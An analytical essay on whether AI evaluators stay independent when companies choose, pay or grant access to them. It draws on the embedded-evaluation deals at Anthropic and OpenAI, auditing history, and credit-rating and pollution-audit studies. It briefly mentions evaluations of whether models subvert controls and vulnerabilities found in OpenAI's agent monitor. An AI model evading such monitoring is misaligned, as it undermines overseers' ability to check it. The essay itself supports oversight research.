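Some payments mostly cover an auditor's costs. Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, reports that METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face hack used $400,000 worth of tokens, the units of text AI companies charge for. OpenAI paid for them. That is a large sum for a small non-profit, but it covered the cost of running the models, so it is little evidence of whether OpenAI liked the findings.

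### The case for competing private verifiers

Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, propose that governments require AI companies to buy oversight from licensed private regulators. Gillian Hadfield is a law and governance scholar, and Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, which such a scheme would regulate. They argue that governments can't write technical rules fast enough to keep up with AI, and that standards written by industry leave decisions about public values to people nobody elected. A market for oversight would give investors a reason to fund better testing methods, and engineers who know how AI companies work a reason to leave them and build those methods.

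They answer the fear of lenient auditors by arguing that verifiers would compete on cost and efficiency but not on safety, because the licence would set the safety outcome. In their example about biological weapons, a group of experts would license only testers whose methods justify high confidence that terrorists couldn't use a model to help make certain toxins, and developers would choose among those testers. In the worked example, a licence might bar any auditor that passes more than 10 per cent of unsafe models. Auditors could then undercut each other only by finding a cheaper way to do a strict audit.

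This works only if the government can measure the outcome. It can judge a verifier of self-driving cars by counting crashes, but it can't wait for biological attacks to judge a verifier of AI models. Hadfield and Clark would have the experts re-examine the testers' methods frequently, so the scheme would depend on those experts' judgment. Price competition could also weaken the threat of losing a licence, because a licence is worth little to a verifier that makes hardly any profit.

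Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* proposes a system that would give companies their own reason to avoid lenient verifiers. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over harm caused by users' misuse of their models. If the government revoked a verifier's licence for negligence, all of that verifier's clients would lose this protection. Suppose a careful developer shares a lenient verifier with nine others, each of which has a 5 per cent chance a year of causing a disaster that leads the government to revoke the verifier's licence. The careful developer would have a 37 per cent chance a year of losing its protection because of the others.

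Arruñada describes a similar conflict in ordinary auditing. When a scandal reveals that an auditor was lenient towards one client, investors also trust the auditor's other clients less. Those clients therefore want the auditor to be strict with everyone, much as the owner of one restaurant in a chain wants the chain to discipline a dirty branch. Ball expects reputation to matter in AI too, because developers need large corporate customers to trust them, especially in regulated industries. Losing a certificate might hurt a developer more than a fine.

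Officials would have to be willing to revoke a licence, though. Ball made revocation drastic so that governments would save it for serious misconduct. But if most frontier developers used the same verifier, revoking its licence would remove legal protection from most of the industry at once. Developers might reasonably expect no official to do this, in which case they could share a lenient verifier with little risk.

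Hadfield and Clark accept that a market with only two or three developers could hardly support competing verifiers. They also accept that verifiers might help their clients cheat, but hope that rivals would expose those that did. They argue that a government could supervise five or ten verifiers more easily than 1,000 AI companies, though this advantage would be much smaller for frontier AI, which has only a handful of developers. Hadfield and Clark blame the failure of the credit-rating agencies on a lack of formal government oversight and on legal protection from liability for mistaken ratings, whereas Weil blames the issuers' power to choose and pay the agencies. The agencies had both problems, so their failure doesn't show which mattered more.

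Whether strict AI audits would make money is also uncertain. *Both eyes open* (Bova, 2024) models a market of 50 auditors and 50 AI companies in which thorough auditing loses money unless the government subsidises it. Paying auditors for each unsafe company they catch works badly in this model, because good auditors deter companies from being unsafe and then earn little from catching them. Deterrence could also hurt an auditor's reputation, since customers who see it fail few models may not be able to tell whether its clients are careful or it is lenient.

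Freedman and Hadfield hope that licensed verification will become a trusted signal, as financial audits did, and allow insurers to price AI risks. Freedman runs Fathom, a non-profit that campaigns for such schemes. Insurers would judge auditors better than most customers would, because insurers would lose money by trusting a lenient auditor.

### Underwriters Laboratories and Arthur Andersen

Supporters of private verification often cite Underwriters Laboratories (UL), whose safety mark appears on billions of products even though manufacturers pay for its tests. Weil replies that UL earned its reputation while it answered to fire insurers, not manufacturers. Insurers backed it when it began in 1894 as the Underwriters' Electrical Bureau, and they needed accurate tests because they had to pay when faulty wiring burned down buildings. Manufacturers, whose customers also want safe products,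 took over the payments later.

UL's history suggests that an auditor can keep a good reputation after companies start paying it, but doesn't show that an auditor could build one while companies pay. Reputation also works more easily for electrical products. Manufacturers sell many copies of the same appliance, and a dangerous fault may soon cause fires that investigators can trace, so d in the formula is high. Weil gives no figures on how often UL passes unsafe products, so the evidence for UL's success is more its standing than its measured accuracy.

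Arthur Andersen is harder to reconcile with the reputation argument. It was one of the five largest accounting firms and, by DeAngelo's reasoning, had a great deal to lose. In 2000 Andersen's worldwide revenue was about $9 billion. Enron paid it $52 million that year, about half of it for services other than the audit. Even if only 5 per cent of Andersen's revenue was profit from reputation, the formula with δ at 0.9 and d at 0.1 gives a limit of about $400 million, nearly eight times what Enron paid in a year. Andersen still approved accounts that greatly overstated Enron's profits.

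The formula treats an audit firm as a single decision-maker, but the partners who worked on Enron had their own careers to protect. If unconscious bias led them to believe their favourable judgments, they wouldn't have weighed the risk of exposure.

Exposure helped destroy Andersen. Clients left in early 2002, and that summer it stopped auditing public companies. But loss of reputation wasn't the only cause, because prosecutors had also charged the firm with obstructing justice by shredding documents. A jury convicted it, and the Supreme Court didn't overturn the conviction until 2005. McLennan and Park add that many of Andersen's staff found jobs at the other large firms, so individual auditors could lose much less than the firm did. The collapse also left only four large firms, which raised worries about competition and gave regulators a reason to keep those four in business. Regulators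 of AI audits would face that problem from the start, because some risks have only one or two credible specialist auditors.

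## Money, access and other ties between AI companies and their evaluators

Between September and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced six agreements to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. The companies chose all the evaluators, but at least three of the six agreements involve no fee. A third view, besides Weil's and the argument from reputation, is that fees matter less than other ties, which could make evaluators lenient even without a fee. An evaluator needs the company's permission to see anything worth reporting, and often its consent to publish. The evaluator's staff may want jobs at the company, and its donors may own shares in the company.

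### The six agreements

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised evaluators the same access as an employee, and Sam Altman of OpenAI made the same promise. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, praises OpenAI's choice of evaluators but points out that their access falls well short of what Altman promised. He also thinks that, of the four agreements, the one with Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, looks much like ordinary contract work.

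| Evaluator | Chosen by | Who pays, and how much | Access | What the evaluator may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accenture | Anthropic | Anthropic pays directly; each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years | Comparable to an employee's | No agreed standard for reporting |
| METR | Anthropic | No fee; Anthropic gives free tokens, equipment and workspace | Six staff with "employee-like" access | Its conclusions, but Anthropic can redact non-public information |
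| Apollo Research | OpenAI | OpenAI supplies tools and computing | Six staff for four months; selected models, training data and researchers | Two reports; OpenAI may ask to redact confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Resembles contract work, according to Mowshowitz | The internal workings of models during training | Some lessons from the work, which is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
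| METR | OpenAI | METR takes no cash from AI companies, but OpenAI has given it free tokens | Models and records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Reports, subject to OpenAI's rules on disclosure periods |
| Transluce | OpenAI | No fee; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace | Six weeks; a handful of models and selected internal tests | Results on released models only; OpenAI may ask to redact non-public information |

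Only the Accenture agreement comes with a large sum. Anthropic writes in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in building capacity for this work. These sums are investments rather than fees. Much of the money could go on staff and tools, and Accenture could earn far less than $1 billion from Anthropic.

Even if Accenture received all of Anthropic's $1 billion, at $200 million a year, the money would be about 0.3 per cent of Accenture's yearly revenue of roughly $70 billion. That is far below the 10 to 15 per cent at which other professions start to worry about a single client. But a small share is only limited reassurance, since Enron's fees came to only 0.6 per cent of Arthur Andersen's revenue.

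Accenture also has a larger commercial interest in Anthropic than the evaluation work. Nine months earlier, Anthropic (2025) had announced that Accenture would train about 30,000 staff on Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and give tens of thousands of its developers Claude Code, a programming tool. It was Anthropic's largest deployment. The companies also planned to sell Claude-based services together to banks, hospitals and governments. If Accenture's evaluators found Claude unsafe, they would damage a product their own firm sells. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter would rule out such an arrangement.

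Reuters' *Anthropic, Accenture To Invest $2 Billion in AI Model Evaluation* (2026) reports that Accenture's shares rose 7 per cent after the announcement. Investors evidently thought being chosen was valuable to Accenture. The rise suggests how much the firm could lose if Anthropic later dropped it, though it can't have been a reward for a favourable finding, since Accenture had not yet reported one.

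Anthropic accepts that paying its own evaluator is not ideal. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that the company would prefer pooled or government funding but is paying the evaluator directly because neither exists yet. A month later, Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Accenture is too big to depend on Anthropic's fees, but its partners still gain when Claude sells well.

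### What free tokens are worth

According to its website, METR has never accepted funding from AI companies and refuses donations made or directed by their employees. Most of its funding comes from donations by foundations and individuals, with some from the UK's AISI and a small contract with the European Union's AI Office. But it accepts "significant free tokens" from AI companies and uses them for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations, so some of them amount to income.

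OpenAI paid for the $400,000 worth of tokens that METR used to investigate the Hugging Face hack. That is 8 per cent of the roughly $5 million that METR (2025) estimated each of its main lines of work could use in 2026. Woollacott (2026), in *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys*, reports that thieves stole one of METR's access keys in March and used $600,000 of credits that METR was not paying for, and that nobody noticed for weeks. METR's normal allowance is presumably large if it could overlook a loss of that size.

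*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that an evaluator who refuses cash but takes millions of dollars' worth of tokens isn't independent, since tokens are the main thing AI companies sell. The comparison with cash goes a little too far, because METR can't pay salaries with tokens that, as Gyges accepts, it would never resell. The tokens' list price also overstates what they cost the company to provide. But METR still depends on AI companies, because it would have to raise much more from donors to buy the tokens itself, and no donation can replace access to an unreleased model.

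### Is there evidence that AI companies pay for favourable findings?

No public evidence shows an AI company paying an auditor more for favourable findings, or in expectation of them. METR and Transluce charge no fee for their embedded work. Anthropic pays Accenture, but that agreement has no published findings to compare with the payment. If OpenAI pays Apollo Research and Goodfire, the amounts don't appear to be public.

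This absence of evidence is a poor guide to how often it happens. To check, a researcher would need to know how much each client paid each auditor, the value of any free tokens, and what other business they did together. They would also need a list of evaluators that companies considered but rejected, or used once and never invited back. Audits that companies commissioned but never published would matter most, since companies may publish only the favourable ones.

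Even complete data might not be enough, because there are few AI audits. In the experiment by Moore and colleagues, imagining that the company had hired them raised auditors' approval rate from 21 to 29 per cent. A researcher would need about 460 audits of each kind to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of that size among real AI audits, by the usual statistical standard, and the field employs only a few hundred people. A better test would give two auditors the same model and the same evidence, with the company paying one and somebody else paying the other.

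### Control over what evaluators see

A company that fears an unfavourable finding can influence the report without mentioning the verdict, by limiting what the evaluator may access. The evaluator will then honestly report that it could not reach a conclusion.

Apollo Research wants to know whether OpenAI's models try to subvert the controls on them. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) lists four areas to examine, from the incentives that training gives a model to whether anyone could detect it reasoning about subversion. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that by early December Apollo was saying OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, perhaps so far that Apollo would be unable to answer its main question. OpenAI may have had good security reasons for doing so, but an inconclusive report would still harm it less than an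 alarming one.

Anthropic also changed the terms of an assessment after it began. METR's staff worked at the company from August to October 2026, studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between safety work and making its models more capable, but Anthropic dropped that check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion on it. That figure would show outsiders how far the company's spending matches what it says about safety.

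Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's limits in unusual detail. OpenAI approves the Transluce staff who take part and decides on each request for further access. Transluce can report publicly which requests OpenAI refused and how much the refusals mattered. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's, and NPR likewise described OpenAI's programme as much more restrictive than Altman had promised.

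The timing of this pilot also gives OpenAI some influence. It runs for six weeks from early December, and the two organisations intend to follow it with a larger assessment in early 2027, but they have not settled the details. Transluce will therefore probably be writing its report on OpenAI while asking OpenAI for more access. Although no money changes hands, Transluce is in a similar position to an accounting firm that hopes to keep a client.

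### Control over what evaluators publish

Anthropic's Amodei said in September that evaluators should be free to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence" a few days later. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cites two people familiar with the companies' private negotiations, who said both had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

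The companies reasonably worried that evaluators would carry trade secrets to their rivals. How a company trains a model can be both commercially valuable and essential to understanding the model's risks. But some of the proposed remedies would weaken evaluators. One would stop an evaluator's embedded staff from working at two AI companies at the same time. That would make secrets harder to leak, but it would also make it harder for a small evaluator to work with several companies, and the evaluator might come to rely on one.

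Auditors in most fields rely on conversations with employees, but under its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo can't publish anything based on such conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer told Apollo that a team had ignored a warning, and OpenAI declined to confirm this, Apollo could tell readers that OpenAI withheld confirmation and that this limits its conclusions, but readers might never hear about the warning.

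Transluce can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. These are likely to include OpenAI's newest and most capable models, which the public knows least about. The unredacted report will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which has authority over OpenAI. The value of this disclosure depends on whether the committee would act on the findings.

The clearest case of redaction so far is in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic let METR publish its highest-level conclusions freely, but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. METR had secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions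 and whether they mattered.

Readers can't check how METR reached its estimate. Bot Mutiny reports that METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. Using benchmark scores alone, METR got a speed-up of between 1.1 and 2.9, depending on its method of analysis. An evaluator could in good faith choose a method that gave a reassuring figure, and with most of the evidence redacted, nobody outside could show that a different method was better. The public therefore has to rely on METR's reputation, but the redactions also make it harder for METR to lose that reputation if its judgment is bad.

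A company's formal rights are a poor guide to how much it will suppress. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe an earlier METR review that Anthropic could have vetoed entirely. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions in response to the company's comments. But that review was light and based only on Anthropic's own report. In the later assessment, METR saw far more confidential evidence, and Anthropic redacted much more. Deeper access may often mean that the evaluator learns more but can show the public a smaller share of it.

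### Jobs, friends and donors

AI companies can offer researchers much higher pay than evaluators can. METR's founder, posting on the Effective Altruism Forum as elizabethbarnes, wrote that METR competes directly with AI companies for researchers, and that the companies' rapidly rising pay makes it harder for METR to hire. An evaluator's employee who hopes to work for an AI company later has a reason to stay on good terms with it, even if the evaluator takes no money from it.

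METR disclosed that a member of the team that assessed Anthropic had received a job offer from the company and declined it. METR had a colleague without this conflict review that person's work. The review could catch an obvious slant, but it would be less likely to catch a question that the team member never asked. To deal with such conflicts in advance, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on disclosing them and on cool-off periods.

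Goodfire's owners may have had more at stake than any evaluator's employee. Mowshowitz cites a report in *The Information*, a technology news site, that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, far more than any plausible audit fee, and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down. The refusal suggests that the owners valued something more than a quick sale, but a firm that could one day sell itself to the company it evaluates still has a reason not to offend it.

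Personal ties are harder to measure. Gyges quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. METR's disclosure of these ties helps readers judge its findings, but Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties would have to withdraw from the audit.

Bak-Coleman's first essay traced many members of the AI Evaluator Forum to funders in the effective altruism movement, and Gyges examines METR's funding. Coefficient Giving, the largest charitable funder of work on AI risk, gets most of its money from investors in Anthropic. It funded the organisation from which METR split off. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. METR has mostly cut its ties with Coefficient, but it recently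 received $10 million from a Coefficient-funded programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Gyges suspects that Coefficient intended the money for METR all along, but admits to having no proof.

METR tries to protect its independence by relying on many different donors and refusing gifts from AI companies' employees. The rule against gifts doesn't cover investors, so a donor with shares in Anthropic can still give to METR or to a fund that supports it.

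These connections are a good reason for disclosure, but they don't show which finding a donor would want. METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models twice as fast is alarming to anyone who fears that AI is developing too quickly to control, but it may be excellent news to an Anthropic shareholder. It would therefore be hard to say whether donor influence would raise or lower the estimate, and a critic who believed that donors had influenced METR could cite a high or a low figure as evidence.

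### Criticism from evaluators with access

METR has criticised a company that gives it access, which evaluators should avoid doing if they fear losing that access. In May 2026, it reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on the danger of AI speeding up AI research, and wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models, which METR thought was too small and badly framed to provide much evidence about the overall risk.

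Three months after METR criticised Anthropic, the company gave it much deeper access, and METR criticised the company again. METR wrote in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic had plausibly already crossed one of its own early warning thresholds.

METR could say this partly because it had read the private version of Anthropic's August report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares that version with the public one. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. In the private version, it gave a central estimate of just under 2 times and called a figure above 2 plausible, although it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would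 have been more informative. The public statement was accurate but more reassuring than the private one, and only an evaluator with access could have pointed that out.

OpenAI also announced plans for two more METR assessments after METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, found vulnerabilities in the system OpenAI used to monitor its own AI agents. One of the planned assessments is another test of OpenAI's monitoring.

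This record is hard to reconcile with Gyges's claim that METR cannot be a meaningful check on Anthropic, but it doesn't rule out a weaker influence on METR. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the models covered by the August report were low. A company can tolerate an evaluator who accepts that conclusion and criticises the reasoning, especially since the criticism makes the agreement more believable. Nobody has yet seen what would happen if METR reported that a valuable model was too dangerous to release. METR has warned that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

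METR has some protection from retaliation. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave it access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. If one company refused to take part next time while the others agreed, outsiders would notice. A newer evaluator working with a single company would not have this protection.

Gyges's other objections would apply even if METR were unbiased. METR had about 35 employees in September 2026 and could not compel Anthropic to do anything. Even a completely honest evaluator of that size can miss most of what happens inside a company with thousands of staff.

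### FrontierMath and Chatbot Arena

Two earlier disputes involved benchmarks, the standard tests AI companies use to compare their models. Neither involved a safety audit, but outsiders have been able to see much more of what happened in both.

In November 2024 the research group Epoch AI published FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems that OpenAI had paid for. The contract prevented Epoch from disclosing this until December, around the time OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25 per cent of the problems. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's role. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions, and Epoch had only a verbal agreement that the company wouldn't train models on them.

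Epoch admitted that it should have pushed harder for openness. It now discloses OpenAI's role and keeps some solutions from the company, so that it can test OpenAI's models on problems whose answers they could not have learned in training. Epoch also reported that the version of o3 released in April 2025 solved only about 10 per cent of the problems, a much lower score than OpenAI's own figure. The two scores aren't directly comparable, because the released model differed from the one OpenAI had tested, Epoch had since updated the set of problems, and OpenAI may have let its model use more computing power. Still, OpenAI's money did not stop Epoch from publishing the lower score. The contract did keep the funding hidden for several weeks, during which readers had no reason to question the benchmark's independence.

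Access gave a few large developers an advantage on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that these developers could test many versions of a model there privately, as Meta did before releasing Llama 4. It also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the leaderboard's data, while 83 models with openly available weights shared about 30 per cent. Developers can use such data to train models that do better on the leaderboard. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with those developers, so the study has its own conflict of interest. The leaderboard's operators disputed some of the figures and said any developer could test models privately.

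The operators have since turned the project into a company, which began selling evaluations to AI developers in September 2025. Within four months it was earning money at a rate of about $30 million a year. The companies whose models it ranks are now also its customers. This creates a conflict of interest that the academic project did not have, though it doesn't show that the rankings have become biased. If the company published what each developer pays, anyone could check whether big customers' models rank higher than their scores on other tests would predict.

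### Where the three views disagree

The first factual disagreement is over whether auditors' findings depend on who pays them. Weil's argument implies that auditors would be stricter if the company neither chose nor paid them. People who trust in reputation expect a well-regarded auditor to report much the same thing whoever pays. If access matters most, paying auditors from a public fund would change little as long as the company still decided what they could see and publish.

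The second disagreement is over what a high fee buys. If Weil's argument is right, a company could pay extra for leniency, although competition between lenient auditors could drive the price down. Defenders of reputation think a company pays extra for a name that customers believe. If the main rewards are access, jobs and influence, we may learn very little from the fee, because an evaluator that charges nothing could still have a lot to lose.

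## Evidence from other industries on whether findings depend on who pays

In several other industries, auditors seem to report more favourable findings when the audited company chooses and pays them. The strongest evidence comes from an experiment with pollution audits in India, where false reports fell by about 80 per cent under a reform that stopped plants from choosing or paying their auditors. But the reform also changed other things, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of payment, and researchers in other industries have had similar trouble.

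### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting industrial plants to submit a yearly audit. Under the standard system, each plant hires and pays a private audit firm, which visits three times a year, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the state regulator. The rules barred firms from auditing the same plant more than three years in a row, limited each audit team to 15 plants a year, and allowed the regulator to revoke a dishonest auditor's certificate. The regulator still considered the reports too unreliable to use against polluters.

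Many auditors charged too little to have taken all the measurements they reported. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000 rupees ($800). Auditors and plants said before the experiment that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees. Lenient auditors competed by charging less, as in the earlier worked example.

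The researchers and the regulator tested a different system in 2009 and 2010 on all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They randomly chose about half of the plants for the new system, which differed from the old one in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund, which the researchers had raised for the study, paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees ($900). This covered the average cost of a proper audit and left a small profit.
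- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings. Auditors knew that these back-checks would happen, but not where.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Towards the end of the second year, the researchers also back-checked a sample of plants under the old system, which let them compare auditors' readings with independent ones in both groups.

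| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the legal limit, according to back-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Gap | 29 points | 5 points |

Under the old system, about 44 per cent of readings should have shown a violation, but auditors reported roughly two-thirds of those as legal. Under the new system, they reported about one violation in seven as legal.

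Auditors under the old system reported a suspicious number of readings just inside the limit, whereas honest measurement errors would have scattered in both directions. For airborne particles, they placed 73 per cent of plants between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, but back-checks found only 19 per cent there. There was less bunching under the new system, but auditors still put 39 per cent of plants in that range when only 14 per cent belonged there.

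Better auditors might have volunteered for the new system, which would have made it look more effective than it was. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 firms in the second year, so Duflo and colleagues could compare each firm with itself. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal at a plant in the new system. Comparing these firms' reports with back-checks pointed the same way, but the sample was too small for a statistically significant result.

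Plants in the new system also polluted less than those in the old one, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. A few extremely dirty plants in the old system account for part of that difference, and the estimate falls to about 0.11 when the researchers limit the influence of the highest 1 per cent of readings. The share of readings within the limit barely changed, because the improvement came almost entirely from the worst polluters. Those plants were most at risk from an accurate report, since the regulator warned plants of closure or cut off their utilities in over 70 per cent of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent where it was less than one and a half times the limit. More honest audits of AI companies might likewise change little unless somebody acted on the findings.

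### Which part of the reform worked?

The Gujarat experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid. The reform also changed who chose the auditor, how much the auditor earned and how likely a false report was to be detected. With only 473 plants, the researchers couldn't test each change separately.

They did find hints about the effects of two of the changes. When the accuracy bonuses began, the pollution levels that auditors reported in the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to those in the old one. The bonuses can't fully explain the new system's higher readings, though, because its auditors had reported higher levels from the start. Back-checks also seemed to have an effect of their own, since audit firms that had recently had one reported more accurately at plants in the old system, where the plants still chose and paid them. If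 that result is reliable, checking an auditor's work can make it more honest even when the payer stays the same. But neither comparison was part of the random assignment, so both are weaker evidence than the main result.

The higher fee probably did little by itself. Fees rose by 21,000 rupees on average, but the extra travel, sampling and laboratory work cost about 26,000, so an auditor who had previously skipped the measurements could make less profit. Duflo and colleagues argue that without back-checks an auditor could pocket a higher fee or pass some of it back to the plant.

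They make a similar argument about the other parts of the reform. If a central fund paid the auditors but plants still chose them, plants could keep choosing lenient ones. If the regulator assigned auditors but nobody checked their work, plants could still bribe them. And if the assigned auditor's fee didn't cover the cost of a proper audit, they would still have a reason to skip the measurements. On this view, the effect of changing who pays depends on what else changes, so there may be no single answer to how much payment matters. The experiment is therefore much better evidence for the whole package than for central funding alone.

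### When Standard & Poor's began charging issuers

A change at a credit-rating agency comes closer to isolating the effect of who pays. Investors paid Standard & Poor's (S&P) for its bond ratings until July 1974, when it began charging the companies that issued the bonds, as its rival Moody's had done since 1970. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds before and after S&P's switch.

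Before S&P began charging issuers, its ratings were lower than Moody's. Afterwards they rose to the same level. An improving economy could have raised both agencies' ratings, but it would not explain why S&P caught up with Moody's on the same bonds. The rise averaged about 20 per cent of a rating category, as if one bond in five had moved up a whole category. Jiang and colleagues, who studied bonds issued from 1971 to 1978, estimate that the higher ratings saved a typical issuer about $51,000 a year in interest, or $222,000 in 2010 dollars.

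S&P's ratings rose only for bonds that would probably earn it larger fees, or whose weaker credit gave the issuer more to gain from a better rating. This pattern would be expected if S&P wanted to please valuable clients, and a general change in its methods would be unlikely to produce it.

Some of the rise may have a more innocent explanation. Becker and Milbourn (2011) say in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* that rating agencies consider an issuer's confidential information only if the issuer pays for the rating. Issuers may therefore have started to give S&P good news that it hadn't known, and riskier companies may have had more of it. Jiang and colleagues' main comparison was between S&P's ratings and another agency's, not the bonds' later defaults, so it shows that S&P became more generous but not that it became less accurate. Similarly, an AI company that pays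 an evaluator may also give it better access, so a more favourable report could be better informed.

The switch also made issuers into clients with new bargaining power, and the researchers attribute the higher ratings to that power. The study is therefore good evidence about the usual arrangement, in which the payer is also a customer the agency wants to keep. It is weaker evidence about a company that must pay a fixed levy and has no say in who receives it.

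### Are ratings better when investors pay?

If issuers' money makes ratings too generous, ratings that investors pay for should be more accurate. The evidence is mixed. Stanford GSB (2005) describes a comparison between Moody's and Egan-Jones, a smaller agency that charges investors. Egan-Jones's ratings followed market prices more closely and responded sooner to good news. But Moody's was better at reflecting bad news and at predicting which bonds would default, which is what most people want a rating for. The two agencies also differed in other ways, including their size and the investors they served.

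Investors also have a stake in ratings, since a bondholder benefits if the bond's rating rises and someone betting against the company benefits if it falls. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) presents preliminary evidence that ratings are biased towards the position of the client who pays for them. The bias was smaller when the rated company had more sophisticated investors, who could presumably recognise a slanted rating. An insurer that paid for an AI audit might similarly prefer an unfavourable report that justified a higher premium.

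Investors can also partly correct for who paid. Badoer, Demiroglu and James found in *Ratings Quality and Borrowing Choice* that investors demanded higher interest on bonds whose issuer-paid rating was more favourable than the investor-paid one. Investors could do this because two agencies had published ratings of the same bond. Readers of AI audits rarely have a second opinion from an auditor paid by someone else.

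Client fees may also erode an auditor's skill, and the effect may last after the fees stop. Lucas (2023), in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, examines S&P's ratings of securities backed by subprime mortgages after the market for new ones collapsed in mid-2007. S&P then had almost no new securities to rate, so it had no fees to win by being generous. Yet in July 2008 it still gave investment-grade ratings to 39 of 257 bonds that analysts at UBS expected to lose all their value, and all 257 did. Lucas concludes that decades of easy income had left S&P without the skill to judge credit risk, so removing the incentive could not make its ratings accurate.

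Some of these forecasts came from Lucas's own research at UBS, so he is comparing S&P partly with himself. Unconscious bias, rather than lack of skill, could also explain S&P's performance. S&P had given the bonds their original high ratings, and Moore and colleagues' account of such bias predicts that auditors will defend their past judgments even when no new fee is at stake. Under either explanation, the episode suggests that changing who pays may not improve findings immediately. If AI evaluators spent years on superficial audits because clients wanted nothing more, a public fund could not buy thorough ones from them right away.

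### Competition between rating agencies

Weil fears that AI companies will play auditors off against each other. Becker and Milbourn looked for this kind of pressure among credit rating agencies in the corporate bond market, after Fitch became a serious rival to S&P and Moody's. Fitch's share of ratings in the typical industry rose from under a tenth in 1997 to about a third by 2007, but it grew much faster in some industries than in others. They used these differences to see how the two older agencies responded. Issuers paid all three agencies throughout, so the study tests the effect of competition for clients, not of a change in who pays.

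S&P's and Moody's ratings rose and became less informative to investors where Fitch had a larger market share. Becker and Milbourn compared companies that S&P rated as risky ("speculative grade") with those it rated as safer ("investment grade"). The risky group was 7.7 times as likely to default within three years where competition was weak, but only 2.2 times as likely where it was strong.

Becker and Milbourn tested several versions of the objection that Fitch might have chosen to expand in industries where ratings were already getting worse. They found no sign that Fitch grew faster in industries with rising profits or more borrowing. Companies' accounts predicted default just as well where Fitch was strong, so those industries were not harder to judge. Issuers could not easily have shopped around for better ratings, because S&P and Moody's rated almost every large public bond whether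 or not the issuer paid. Becker and Milbourn think competition reduced the future profits an agency could expect from a good reputation (the R in McLennan and Park's formula), and so weakened its reason to protect that reputation.

Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) dispute this result in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* They used the same measure of competition but corrected differently for hidden differences between industries. They found no relation between Fitch's share and the level of ratings, and concluded that competition had not inflated them. This weakens the claim that Fitch caused ratings to rise, but it doesn't directly explain why ratings became worse at predicting defaults.

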